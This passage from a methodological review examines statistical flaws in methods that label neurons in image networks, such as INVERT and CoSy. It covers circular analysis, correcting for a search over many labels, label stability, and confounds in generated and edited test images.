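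Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009) explain the general form of this mistake in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*. They call it double dipping, which means using the same data to select results and then to test them. Measurements always contain noise, and selection favours those whose noise happens to point in the expected direction. Anyone who then tests the selected results on the same data counts that noise as evidence.

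The effect appears in simulated brain scans where a small region responds equally to conditions A and B and not at all to C and D. The analysis first selects places that respond more to A than to D, then compares A with B in the same data. The true difference between A and B is zero, but the test was significant at the 0.05 level in 20 of 100 simulations, when about five would be expected. Places where noise had raised the response to A were more likely to be selected.

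The mistake was common in neuroscience. Kriegeskorte and colleagues examined 134 brain-imaging papers that five leading journals published in 2008 and found it in 57 of them. They don't conclude that all 57 were wrong, since the distortion may be small or may not affect the main claim.

We can run the signed-rank test on all 33 rates at each threshold to see how much the selection matters for the error margins. The p-values in the last column come from the printed rates.

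| Threshold | Rates that fell, of 33 | Selected results | Published p-value, selected only | p-value, all 33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28 | 13 | 0.00012 | below 0.0001 |
| 20% of peak | 28 | 15 | 0.00043 | below 0.0001 |
| 40% of peak | 18 | 21 | 0.048 | 0.10 |
| 60% of peak | 15 | 23 | 0.058 | 0.51 |

At the two lower thresholds, the fall doesn't depend on the selection. At 40% the evidence for a fall is weak, and at 60% there is no sign of one. The researchers write that the result was significant at every threshold, but their full table lists a p-value of 0.058 at 60%. That value seems too low. Recalculating from the printed rates reproduces the other published p-values but gives about 0.29 for the 23 selected results at 60%.

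The combined p-value of 5.6 × 10⁻⁷ is also flawed because it treats related results as independent. The 72 results come from only 25 concepts, because many concepts appear at several thresholds. A photograph that activates a neuron above 60% of its peak is also above the three lower thresholds, so it can count four times. Lazic (2010) describes this error in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*. The 33 concepts overlap too. For example, "road and car", "road and automobile" and "route and car" all belong to neuron 51. The p-values for all 33 rates are therefore probably too small as well.

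Selecting results does no harm if the final test uses held-out data. *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* (2026), for example, leaves 30% of its images untouched until validation. Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler could have selected concepts on half of the ADE20K photographs and tested them on the other half.

Even a sound test of this kind would only show that false-alarm rates fall on average, whereas the error margins are upper limits for individual neurons. Checking a neuron's limit requires a confidence interval for its false-alarm rate on new images. For "buffet" on ADE20K, the 95% interval runs from about 23% to 29%, well above the supposed limit of 12.4%.

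## INVERT: choosing the best of many labels and then testing it

A program that searches for labels can also choose a label and test it on the same data. Bykov and colleagues introduced the labelling method INVERT (Inverse Recognition) in 2023. It calculates a neuron's AUC for every label on a list, picks the label with the highest AUC, and gives a Mann–Whitney p-value for that label based on the same images. The researchers offer the p-value as protection against labels that fit by chance, but an ordinary p-value doesn't account for the search across many labels.

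### How the search works

Most of the examples use the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. Each class has 50 of these images. WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy, adds 473 broader categories such as "truck", for a total of 1,473 labels.

A single label may be too narrow for a neuron that responds to several kinds of vehicle, so INVERT also builds formulas with AND, OR and NOT. There are far too many formulas to try them all. INVERT uses a beam search, which keeps only a few of the best candidates at each step:

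1. Calculate the AUC for all 1,473 labels and their negations, and keep the best three, for example.
2. Combine each of the three with every label and every negation, using both AND and OR. This gives 17,676 new formulas.
3. Keep the best three formulas and repeat step 2 until they reach the chosen length.

For formulas of five labels, the search calculates about 74,000 AUCs per neuron.

The user can also limit the concept fraction, the share of images that fit the formula. The default maximum is one half, which rules out labels such as "not a garbage truck". There is no default minimum, but a minimum of 1% would require a formula to fit at least 500 images.

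The table shows how the minimum affects the label chosen for neuron 88 in ResNet18, a small image classifier. It lists the neuron's best three-label formulas from narrowest to broadest. The image counts were calculated from the published fractions, and the z-scores from the standard error without ties.

| Label | Images that fit | AUC | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| recreational vehicle OR trailer truck OR garbage truck | 150 | 0.96 | 19 |
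| (recreational vehicle OR truck) AND NOT pickup | 350 | 0.92 | 27 |
| (public transport OR motor vehicle) AND NOT car | 800 | 0.82 | 31 |

Without a minimum, the AUC favours narrow labels. An image of a fire engine that activates the neuron counts against the first label, but only as one of 49,850 non-target images. The z-score favours broad labels because they have more target images. A user can't determine from either number how broad the label should be.

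Bykov and colleagues compare several labels for neuron 592 in a vision transformer, another type of image network, to show that the p-value can be used to reject a bad label. A poor label has a p-value of 0.35, while all the labels that INVERT found have p-values below 0.005. Only the poor label's p-value can be read in the usual way, because INVERT picked the others by searching through many labels.

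### Recovering labels that are already known

Bykov and colleagues also tested INVERT on output neurons, whose meanings are known. They counted a chosen label as correct if it matched the neuron's class. They compared INVERT with Network Dissection, the region-overlap method of Bau and colleagues.

| Network | Images | INVERT | Network Dissection |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | ImageNet | 73.2% | 19.2% |
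| GoogleNet | ImageNet | 82.2% | 19.7% |
| DenseNet161 | ImageNet | 86.9% | 19.1% |
| Mask R-CNN | MS COCO | 98.8% | 95.1% |
| FCN | MS COCO | 95.2% | 95.2% |

The large gap on ImageNet may come more from the data than from the methods. Network Dissection needs the outlines of objects, but ImageNet only has rectangles drawn around them, so the researchers used those. On MS COCO, which has proper outlines, the methods are almost equal. The percentages are consistent with 80 and 77 correct answers out of 81 for Mask R-CNN, and 20 out of 21 for both methods on FCN. However, the two MS COCO networks were trained to locate objects, which probably makes their neurons easier to label by overlap.

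The ImageNet comparison used 20,000 of the 50,000 images, or about 20 per class. Many of INVERT's errors are probably confusions between similar classes, such as two breeds of dog, whose AUCs can be almost the same.

The results show that INVERT can often find the right label when one exists and is on the list. They don't test the p-value, because every output neuron has a meaning. Testing it would require neurons without a meaning, to see how often their best label passes.

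### What the best of 1,000 meaningless labels would score

Suppose a neuron's activations have nothing to do with any ImageNet class. For one class, the standard error of the AUC is about 0.041, so the AUC will usually be between 0.42 and 0.58. Among 1,000 independent classes, the highest z-score is 3.24 on average. The best label would therefore have an AUC of about 0.5 + 3.24 × 0.041 = 0.63 and an ordinary p-value of about 0.001.

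The table shows how the best AUC depends on the number of unrelated labels, each with 50 images. The last column gives the AUC that a label needs to pass a two-sided test at 0.05 after a Bonferroni correction for the number of labels.

| Labels searched | Average AUC of the best | AUC needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| 1,000 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| 10,000 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
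| 100,000 | 0.68 | 0.71 |

ImageNet's classes don't overlap, so treating them as independent is reasonable. Including the 473 broader categories hardly changes the result, because they have more images each and their AUCs vary less around 0.5. A Bonferroni correction for all 1,473 labels still requires an AUC of about 0.67.

An uncorrected threshold gives almost no protection against coincidental labels. If all 1,000 classes were unrelated to the neuron, at least one would almost certainly have an AUC above 0.5 and a two-sided p-value below 0.05. All of INVERT's labels for neuron 592 have p-values below 0.005, but even at that threshold, the chance of at least one coincidental result in the same direction is 92%. The actual p-values may be far smaller, but the published limit alone doesn't rule out chance.

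A strong label passes easily even with the correction. A single class with an AUC of 0.9 has a z-score of almost 10, while the correction requires about 4.1. The correction matters for neurons whose best class has an AUC of 0.60 to 0.67, because an ordinary test would confirm their labels.

### Longer formulas make luck more powerful

La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, give a formula for the number of possible labels. With C basic labels and m ways to connect them, the number of formulas with up to three labels is

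C + m·C(C − 1) + m²·C(C − 1)(C − 2).

With 1,473 labels and three connectives (OR, AND, and AND NOT), there are about 29 billion three-label formulas. A Bonferroni correction for all of them requires a z-score of about 7.1, which is stricter than necessary because many of the formulas are equivalent, such as "A OR B" and "B OR A". The three labels for neuron 88 have z-scores of 19 to 31, so chance can't explain them.

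Correcting only for the formulas that the beam search evaluated is not enough, because those formulas depend on the data. The search builds new ones from labels that have already done well. In the example with 1,000 unrelated classes, a search might use OR to join the five with the highest AUCs. Their z-scores average about 2.85, and the combined label has an AUC of about 0.62, slightly below that of the best single class. But the combined label has 250 images instead of 50, so its standard error is only 0.018 and its z-score is 6.4. The ordinary p-value is below one in a billion, even though none of the five classes is related to the neuron.

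A Bonferroni correction for 74,000 formulas requires a z-score of about 5.0, so this label would pass. But there are about eight trillion ways to choose five classes out of 1,000, and correcting for all of them raises the required z-score to 7.8, which the label doesn't reach. INVERT's search may not find this exact formula, but it also tends to combine labels that score well by chance.

A beam search doesn't always find the best formula. La Rosa and Gilpin developed a search that always does, scoring formulas by the overlap between regions instead of the AUC. Beam search had returned a different formula for 9% of neurons in a ResNet, 23% in AlexNet and 39% in DenseNet. For the ResNet neurons whose formula differed, the new search raised the average overlap only from 0.073 to 0.077, on a scale from 0 to 1. Since a beam search usually comes this close to the maximum, it also gets most of the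 increase in score that a full search would get by chance.

AND can create a different problem by reducing a label to very few images. Bykov and colleagues labelled neurons in four layers using ADE20K photographs, which can show many concepts at once. With single labels, the average AUC was between 0.88 and 0.90. With two labels per formula, it rose above 0.995 in all four layers, but the average overlap with the neurons' active regions stayed below 0.01.

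One likely explanation is that many of these formulas fit only a few images. If a label fits a single image, its AUC is the share of other images that activate the neuron less. For an unrelated label, this share is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, so the highest AUC among 1,000 such labels would average 0.999. With two images per label, it would still average about 0.98. A search that starts with a fairly good label can add a second concept that happens to appear only in the images with the highest activations.

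A minimum concept fraction prevents this. Bykov and colleagues introduced it to get broader labels, but it also limits how high an unrelated label can score by chance. If 1,000 unrelated labels have 500 images each, the highest AUC among them averages only about 0.54.

### Choosing on one half and testing on the other

The simplest remedy is to split the images in half at random, run the whole search on one half, and test only the winning label on the other. The researcher doesn't need to count the formulas, because luck in the first half has no effect on the second. The AUC from the second half is also a fair estimate of the label's quality, whereas the AUC from the search tends to be too high.

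Splitting ImageNet leaves 25 images per class in each half and raises the standard error to 0.058. But the researcher tests only one label on the second half, so an AUC of 0.61 is enough, compared with 0.67 for Bonferroni on all the images. This advantage disappears if the researcher tests all 512 neurons in ResNet18's last hidden layer and also corrects for the number of neurons, because each label then needs an AUC of about 0.73 with the split and 0.72 without it. The split still has the advantage for longer formulas, because the correction on the full set would have to cover billions of candidates.

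The two halves share any peculiarities of the collection, so a separate collection gives a stronger test. Bykov and colleagues ran something close to this test with Caltech101, another set of photographs. For each of 46 Caltech101 classes, they chose the neuron with the highest AUC for the matching ImageNet class. They then classified the Caltech101 images using only these 46 neurons, without further training. Accuracy was between 40% and 63% in four networks, compared with about 2% for guessing. Neurons that had the highest AUC on ImageNet only by luck would have done no better than guessing. But the experiment used only the best neuron for each class, so it provides little evidence about the labels of all the other neurons.

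A second set of images loses its value as a test if it also decides which labels to keep. Ji and colleagues choose labels on ImageNet and then generate new images of each labelled concept. They score each label by the share of these images whose activation is above the neuron's top-1% threshold on ImageNet, and discard every label that scores below the average. On ResNet-50, the average for the remaining labels is 86.3%, up from 72.9% before this verification step.

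Discarding the lower scores would raise any average. If scores were spread evenly from 46% to 100%, the average would be 73%, and removing every score below that would raise it to 86.5%. The step can still help by removing labels that don't work. To measure how good the remaining labels are, the researchers would need to generate new images for them.

### Shuffling the activations and recording the maximum

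A permutation test can account for the search without giving up half of the images. The researcher randomly shuffles the neuron's activations among the images, repeats the whole search, and records only the highest score. After many shuffles, the researcher compares the original winning label's score with the recorded scores, which show how well the best label does when no label is related to the neuron.

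Each shuffle leaves the labels unchanged, so an image labeled "garbage truck" is still labeled "truck" as well. The permutation test therefore accounts for overlap between labels, which the Bonferroni correction ignores. When labels overlap a lot, the permutation test requires a less extreme result than Bonferroni to reach significance.

The choice of score matters when some labels have far fewer images than others. If the researcher records the highest AUC after each shuffle, it will nearly always come from one of the rarest labels, because their AUCs vary most. A broad label with a real but moderate AUC might then fail the test. Recording the highest z-score instead makes labels of different sizes more comparable. For formulas, the researcher must repeat the beam search after every shuffle, since testing only the original winner would again ignore that it was selected from many candidates.

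Two studies from 2026 use these corrections on a network that works with tables instead of images. Knauer and Rodner (2026), in *In Search of Grandmother Cells*, looked for neurons that respond to a single diagnosis code in emergency-department records. They scored every pair of neuron and code by how strongly and exclusively the two were linked, picked the best pair for each of four prediction tasks, and applied a Bonferroni correction for all pairs. The best pair was significant in only two tasks. In the other two, the corrected p-values were 0.89 and 1.00, so a search through that many pairs could easily have found one as good by chance.

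Knauer and Rodner acknowledge that their formulas assume independent scores, although diagnosis codes form a hierarchy in which "cardiogenic shock", for example, is a kind of "shock". A follow-up, *ConceptTracer* (Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner, 2026), replaced the formulas with shuffles that moved all the codes together, and used the maximum score to correct for multiple testing. Fewer than 1% of the network's 4,608 neurons had a significant link to a particular code.

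*Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons* (2026) instead applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to 72 labels for groups of neurons in models that process speech and text. The test for each label compares the effect of its chosen neurons on the model's output with that of random groups of the same size. Forty-three labels were significant before the correction and 42 after. The procedure corrects for the number of labels tested, but if each p-value came from the best result of a search, it would first need one of the remedies above.

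### How often the same label wins

A significant result for the winning label doesn't show that the label is better than the runner-up. A neuron that responds to dogs in general will have a high AUC for dozens of breeds. Any of those breeds would pass the permutation test, and a few photographs may determine which one ranks first.

Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, calculate how far the winner can fall short of the truly best label. Suppose there are C labels and N images, and a share ρ of the images fits each label. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, no label's measured AUC differs from its true AUC by more than

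r = √(ln(2C/δ)/(2ρ(1 − ρ)N)).

The winner's true AUC is then at most 2r below the best label's, because the search can overestimate the winner's AUC by at most r and underestimate the best label's by at most r.

For ImageNet's 1,000 classes and δ = 0.05, r is 0.33, so the guarantee allows a gap of up to 0.65 and is practically useless. If each label fitted 10% of the images, the gap would be at most 0.07. Reducing r to 0.05 for labels that fit one image in 1,000 would take more than two million images. The bound has to hold for any distribution of activations, so typical errors are much smaller.

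Yan and colleagues also measure stability directly with the bootstrap. They resample the images 100 times, run the labelling method on each resample, and count how often it chooses each label. They do this for CLIP-Dissect and Network Dissection on three networks.

| Network | Method | Average share of runs won by the top label | Labels needed to cover 90% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | CLIP-Dissect | 67% | 3.1 |
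| ResNet-50 | Network Dissection | 79% | 2.1 |
| ViT-B/16 | CLIP-Dissect | 51% | 5.9 |
| ViT-B/16 | Network Dissection | 91% | 1.3 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | CLIP-Dissect | 54% | 5.6 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | Network Dissection | 28% | 7.0 |

In the worst case, the most frequent label is chosen in barely a quarter of the runs. The study doesn't include INVERT, but close AUCs would cause the same problem. Suppose two labels have AUCs of 0.90 and 0.89, each with an independent standard error of 0.02. The second label would have the higher AUC in about a third of new collections.

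Yan and colleagues suggest reporting a set of labels instead of one. They add labels, starting with the most frequent, until the set covers 95 of the 100 runs. They also derive a minimum probability that the set contains the right label, but this guarantee is doubtful. It requires the right label to be on the list and to beat all others by a clear margin. The derivation also treats the 100 runs as independent, although they all use the same original images. If the wrong label happens to fit those images best, most of the runs will choose it.

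An unstable label isn't always a bad sign. The competing words may describe much the same response, like "bidet" and "toilet" in the SUN2012 reruns, and counting them together would be fairer. Sometimes the images can't separate two labels. In one example from La Rosa and Gilpin, the beam search returned "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", while the full search returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit". The two formulas differ only for ball pits in dining rooms, and the collection has no such images, so both get the same score. The first seems to imply that the neuron ignores ball pits in dining rooms, which nobody has tested.

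*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that researchers should test an explanation against specific alternatives. For a neuron label, the obvious alternative is the label with the second-highest score. The researcher can calculate both labels' AUCs on held-out images and bootstrap a confidence interval for the difference. If the interval includes zero, the researcher should report a broader category that covers both labels, or a short list of labels.

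### When the right label isn't on the list

These remedies don't help if the list lacks the right label. INVERT gave neuron 154 in ResNet18 the label "African chameleon". Bykov and colleagues knew that some ImageNet photographs have Chinese watermarks and that networks can learn to rely on them. They added 50 images with Chinese watermarks and 50 with Latin ones, along with a label for each group. INVERT then relabelled the neuron "Chinese text", with an AUC of 0.99.

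The neuron also has one of the three largest weights for the class "carton", which makes little sense for a chameleon detector. The label "African chameleon" could still have passed a test on held-out images from the same collection and won every bootstrap run. The researchers found the better label because they already suspected watermarks and made images to test for them.

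## Generated and edited images as test groups

Bykov and colleagues found out that the "African chameleon" neuron responds to Chinese watermarks only because they suspected it and made pictures to check. A text-to-image model, which generates a picture from a written description, can supply test pictures for almost any label. Generated pictures of chameleons would rarely have Chinese watermarks, so a neuron that responds only to the watermarks would probably fail a test on those pictures.

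### CoSy: drawing the label

Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, turned this idea into a general test with three steps:

1. A text-to-image model draws pictures of the label, usually 50.
2. The network processes these pictures and a control group of real photographs, usually the validation images of the collection it was trained on. Each image gives one activation, after average pooling if the neuron produces a map.
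3. Two scores compare the activations of the two groups.

Call the activations on the m generated images b and those on the n control images a. The scores are

AUC = (number of pairs with a < b)/(n·m)

MAD = (average of b − average of a)/s,

where s is the standard deviation of the control activations. MAD stands for mean activation difference. The AUC formula counts only strict wins, like the one for INVERT, so ties lower the score.

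If the three target images from the earlier example (0, 2 and 5) were generated and the four non-target images (0, 0, 1 and 3) were the controls, their average activations would be 2.33 and 1. The standard deviation of the controls is 1.41, so the MAD is 0.94. If the highest target activation were 50 instead of 5, the MAD would rise to 11.5 and the AUC would stay the same. The MAD has no upper limit and is a poor indicator of how many of the generated images activate the neuron.

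The main advantage of CoSy is that it can test any label without an annotated collection. The generated pictures are also held out, since no labelling method has used them. The computing time is moderate. On three graphics processors, Kopf and colleagues took about 12 minutes to generate 150 pictures, 50 for each of three labels. At that rate, generating pictures for one label per neuron would take about 34 hours for all 512 neurons in ResNet18's last hidden layer.

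### Checks on output neurons

The researchers first compared prompts for generating images, using CLIP to measure how similar the results were to ImageNet photographs of the same class. "Realistic photo of a close up of" the concept gave the highest similarity (0.72) and "a painting of" the lowest (0.64). For scenes, where a close-up makes less sense, "photo of" worked best.

They then tested 50 output neurons in each of four ImageNet networks, since their correct labels are known. The average AUC was 0.98 or 0.99 for the correct label and between 0.44 and 0.49 for a randomly chosen class. The average MAD was between 6.5 and 13.1 for correct labels and close to zero for random ones. Generating the images again with ten different random seeds hardly changed the AUC for any of the six classes tested.

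The AUCs for random labels vary widely around their averages, with a standard deviation of 0.21 to 0.23. The usual formula gives a standard error of only 0.041 for 50 target images and 50,000 controls. With that many images, an AUC of 0.58 is enough to pass a two-sided Mann–Whitney test at 0.05. If the AUCs roughly follow a normal distribution, about three in ten random labels would reach that AUC, compared with the one in forty expected by chance.

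The spread is so wide because 50 drawings of a submarine look much alike. A coffee mug neuron has similar activations for all of them, so they rank high or low together. Judging by the spread, 50 generated images provide about as much evidence as two independent ones about whether a label fits better than a random one.

Many of these passes would not strictly be false positives. A coffee mug neuron may really respond more to teapots than to the average photograph, but "teapot" is still the wrong label. Kopf and colleagues report scores instead of p-values, which avoids the problem as long as readers don't treat every AUC above 0.58 as a success. About one in twenty random labels would reach an AUC of 0.8.

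### Which labelling method scores best

Kopf and colleagues used CoSy to compare INVERT and CLIP-Dissect with MILAN, which writes a free-form description of the image regions that activate a neuron most. They tested 50 neurons near the output of each of six networks. The table gives the average AUCs and the method with the highest MAD.

| Network | Training images | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT | Highest MAD |
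|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | ImageNet | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.93 | CLIP-Dissect |
| ResNet50 | ImageNet | 0.44 | 0.95 | 0.96 | CLIP-Dissect |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.89 | INVERT |
| DINO ViT-S/8 | ImageNet | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.73 | CLIP-Dissect |
| DenseNet161 | Places365 | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.85 | CLIP-Dissect |
| ResNet50 | Places365 | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.94 | CLIP-Dissect |

MILAN is clearly the worst, but it is uncertain whether INVERT or CLIP-Dissect is better. INVERT has the higher AUC in four networks, but with only 50 neurons per network, most of the differences could be due to chance. The two clear exceptions are INVERT's lead on ViT-B/16 and CLIP-Dissect's lead on DINO. INVERT also chooses its labels by AUC, which the researchers acknowledge may give it an advantage on that score.

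A low score can mean that the label is wrong or that the text-to-image model can't draw it. MILAN produces labels such as "white areas" and "nothing", and it's unclear what a picture of "nothing" should show. The researchers reply that a label should be understandable to people, so one that can't be drawn is a poor label. That is reasonable for "nothing", but "white areas" may accurately describe a neuron in an early layer. Scores were lower in early layers for all methods, and trouble drawing simple textures and colours could be part of the reason.

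*LINE* (2026), a newer labelling method, also uses CoSy as a benchmark. LINE generates images of candidate concepts while it searches for a label. If a text-to-image model often adds something to its pictures of a concept, such as a certain background, a wrong label could score well in both the search and the benchmark. Real photographs of the concept would be a better check for such a method.

### Photographs and their generated versions

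CoSy compares generated images of the target concept with real control images, so the two groups differ in whether they are generated as well as in the concept. The comparison is only fair if a generated crosswalk activates the neuron about as much as a photographed one. Kopf and colleagues checked this for output neurons and found that activations were slightly higher on generated images than on photographs of the same class, but the two ranges overlapped widely.

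Sen Sarma and colleagues found the opposite for hidden neurons. They generated two versions of each of 793 SUN2012 photographs. They made the first from a text prompt that named the scene and listed its annotated objects, and the second from a similar prompt plus the photograph itself, with settings that kept its layout. They then compared the activations of the 64 neurons from their retrained SUN2012 network, using the Wilcoxon signed-rank test for pairs.

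The main comparison used neurons whose confirmed label matched an object in the photograph's annotations. These neurons responded less to the generated version than to the photograph. The photograph gave the higher activation in 66% of pairs when the picture was generated from text alone, and in 74% when generation was guided by the photograph. The rank-biserial correlation, which is 0 if neither version tends to give higher activations, was 0.42 in the first case and 0.66 in the second.

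The average drop was 0.74 for pictures generated from text and 1.20 for those guided by the photograph. The 25 confirmed neurons in this network have an average activation of about 2.9 on web images of their concept and 0.9 on other web images, a difference of 2.0. As a rough guide, replacing the target photographs with generated pictures could therefore remove a third to more than half of that difference.

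The next table shows how the AUC changes if generation shifts every activation by half a standard deviation, assuming activations are normally distributed with equal spread in both groups.

| Label | AUC with real target images | Generated images activate less | Generated images activate more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong (averages 2 standard deviations apart) | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| Weak (half a standard deviation apart) | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
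| Meaningless | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.64 |

When the test images are generated, a downward shift in activations makes a weak label look meaningless, and an upward shift makes a meaningless one look weak but real. Researchers can avoid both errors by also generating the control images with the same model and style of prompt, because any shift that affects all generated images equally then cancels out.

The direction of the shift is hard to predict for a new network. CoSy prompts for a close-up of one object, which probably gives a clearer example of the concept than most photographs do. Sen Sarma and colleagues prompted for whole scenes with many objects, and the model may have left some out. Their text prompt, if they used it as printed, also specified a photo of a "⟨scene_class⟩ interior" even for the five of the ten scene classes that are outdoors, such as street and snowy mountain.

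The ranking of the two ways of generating images also reversed in a second experiment. On ADE20K photographs with a ResNet50V2 network, the effect was 0.57 for images generated from text and 0.19 for those guided by the photograph. With FLUX, a newer text-to-image model, the effects were 0.52 and 0.21. The researchers suggest that the guided method distorted low-resolution photographs, which could explain the larger effect on SUN2012.

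### Why the largest effects are inflated

Sen Sarma and colleagues also report much larger effects, 0.99 and 0.97, for neurons they selected by activation on the photograph instead of by the photograph's annotations. They counted a pair only if the photograph produced at least 80% of the neuron's highest activation on any photograph.

Because of regression to the mean, this selection guarantees a drop in most pairs, even if generated images generally activate the neuron as much as photographs do. A photograph with an unusually high activation usually owes part of it to details that happen to raise the activation, such as the angle or the lighting. The generated version has different details, which will usually raise it less.

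If both kinds of image have the same average activation μ and the same spread, and the activations within pairs have a correlation of r, the best linear prediction for the generated version of a photograph with activation x is

μ + r(x − μ).

For example, suppose the average activation is 1 and a photograph's activation is 8. The predicted activation for the generated version is 6.6 if the correlation is 0.8, and 4.5 if it is 0.5. Neither drop means that the neuron generally responds less to generated images.

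As a control, the researchers repeated the analysis with compressed and blurred copies of the photographs to check whether poor image quality could explain their results. Positive effects in the table mean higher activations on the original photograph.

| Version compared with the photograph | Neurons chosen by annotation | Neurons chosen by high activation |
|---|---|---|
| Generated from text | 0.42 | 0.99 |
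| Generated with the photograph as guide | 0.66 | 0.97 |
| JPEG compression | −0.07 | 0.50 |
| Mild blur | 0.03 | 0.60 |
| Medium blur | 0.21 | 0.69 |

Compression and mild blur have almost no effect on neurons chosen by annotation, but choosing pairs by high activation produces effects of 0.50 and 0.60. The researchers take this to mean that strongly activated neurons are somewhat sensitive to image quality. Regression to the mean is a simpler explanation, since it predicts a drop after any change that slightly alters the activations. The effects of 0.42 and 0.66 are the better estimates because they aren't subject to regression to the mean.

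They also counted the neurons above 80% of their peak activation on each photograph, then counted how many of those neurons stayed above it on the generated version. The second count can't exceed the first, so the effect size is 1.000 in every experiment, including the one with compression. The size of the drop is more informative. The average count fell from 0.80 neurons per photograph to 0.48 after compression, 0.16 with guided generation and 0.06 with generation from text.

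A simple check would be to reverse the selection by choosing pairs in which the generated version activates the neuron strongly, then measuring how much less the photograph activates it. If the drop is about as large in that direction, generated images differ from the photographs but don't activate the neurons less overall.

### A picture of a crosswalk also shows a road

Even a perfect text-to-image model wouldn't eliminate confounds. Suppose a neuron activates equally on all roads and on nothing else. If all the crosswalk images and 20% of the comparison images show a road, the neuron's AUC for "crosswalk" is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × ½ = 0.90. The ADE20K crosswalk neuron had an AUC of about 0.89, so this score alone can't rule out that it is a road neuron. Generated images would give a similar result, because a model that draws a crosswalk will normally draw the road too.

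Ji and colleagues argue that a label inferred from a neuron's activations on a collection of images is only a hypothesis based on observation, and that it needs to be tested with an intervention. They compare this to neuroscience, where researchers first record which neurons are active during a task and then run controlled experiments to find out what the neurons do.

They intervene by generating images of the proposed concept and measuring how often these strongly activate the neuron. One ResNet-18 neuron had two proposed labels, "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". It activated strongly for 26% of the images generated for the first label and 98% of those for the second, so the researchers rejected the first label and kept the second.

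The argument is sound, but this intervention changes too many things at once. A model that generates a curly dense coat may well generate a whole dog, and one that generates a small round beard may generate a man. The difference between 26% and 98% could come from the dogs rather than their coats. The experiment does rule out peculiarities of the original collection, such as watermarks. To separate the effect of the coat from that of the dog, the researchers would need pictures of dogs with smooth coats and of other animals with curly coats.

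### Changing one object at a time

A paired test can isolate the crosswalk's effect on the neuron. The researcher takes photographs of streets, removes the crosswalk from each with an image editor, and compares the neuron's activations before and after. If the neuron responds to roads, cars or buildings instead, its activation should stay about the same. The researcher can also run the reverse test by adding crosswalks to streets that have none.

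One pair of conditions may not be enough. A neuron that responds to crosswalks only on a road would pass this test, and so would one that responds to white stripes anywhere. To tell the two neurons apart, the researcher also needs pictures of stripes elsewhere, such as on a wall or a lawn.

*A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) describes MAIA, a program that automates such experiments. MAIA uses GPT-4V, a model that processes text and images, to write and run short programs that test a neuron. It can retrieve the 15 ImageNet images that activate the neuron most, generate new images and edit existing ones. In one experiment, it added antelope horns to a picture of a horse. If the neuron responds to the horns, its activation should rise even though the rest of the animal is still a horse.

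The researchers also applied MAIA to a case with a known confound. They trained ResNet-18 on Spawrious, a dataset of generated images of four dog breeds in which each breed tends to appear with one kind of background, such as snow or a beach. In the test images, the breeds appear with different backgrounds. A neuron that responds to snow can therefore seem to detect a breed in the training images but cause the network to misclassify test images.

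The researchers had MAIA experiment on each of the 50 most informative neurons to find those that respond to a single breed whatever the background. MAIA selected 22. The researchers then trained a simple classifier on these neurons, using only images with the original breed and background pairings, and measured its accuracy on the test images.

| Neurons used | Number | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All neurons in the original network | 512 | 73.1% |
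| The 50 most informative | 50 | 77.9% |
| Random choice from the 50 | 22 | 70.5% |
| Standard statistical selection | 22 | 75.7% |
| Chosen with MILAN's labels | 23 | 78.6% |
| Chosen by MAIA | 22 | 83.7% |

MAIA's selection of neurons was better than the one based on MILAN's labels, which describe only the images that activate a neuron most. It's hard to tell from those images whether a neuron responds to a breed or to its usual background, whereas MAIA could create a picture of the same breed against a different background. The result supports the selection as a whole, but it doesn't show that all 22 neurons respond only to a breed, and the researchers don't report a test for each neuron.

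Rott Shaham and colleagues also built 85 artificial neurons whose correct labels they knew. Some respond to one concept, some to either of two, and some to a concept only when another is present, such as a dog with a leash. Human judges who compared pairs of labels with the correct one preferred MAIA's label to MILAN's in 73% of cases and to a human expert's in 53%.

### What can go wrong with edits

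Image editors make mistakes. The one MAIA used sometimes left the object in place, removed the wrong one or changed too much of the picture. The researchers found that asking for a replacement, such as a plain shirt instead of a bowtie, worked better than asking for a removal. Someone has to check the edited pictures, preferably without knowing their activations, because knowing them makes it tempting to discard only the edits that contradict the label.

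Editing can also lower activations by itself. Sen Sarma and colleagues' guided pictures were meant to keep the photograph's content and layout, but the relevant neurons responded less to them. A sham edit can measure this effect by redrawing the picture with the crosswalk still in it, or by removing something unrelated of similar size, such as a parked car. Suppose the average activation is 4.2 on the original streets, 3.4 after sham edits and 0.9 after removing the crosswalk. The crosswalk then accounts for a drop of 2.5, and the other 0.8 comes from the editing.

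Sham edits also protect against regression to the mean. MAIA often starts with the 15 images that activate the neuron most, and almost any change to those will lower the activation. The sham edit starts from the same images, so it should cause much of the same drop. Choosing the street images before measuring their activations would avoid the problem altogether.

Rott Shaham and colleagues warn that MAIA still needs human supervision because it tends to look for confirmation and draw conclusions from few images. Later programs keep its basic design. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) builds on MAIA's tools, including the image editor. *AnyBottle* (2026) gives a MAIA-style agent up to 25 rounds to label a concept and instructs it to prefer small experiments with one to three prompts or edits each.

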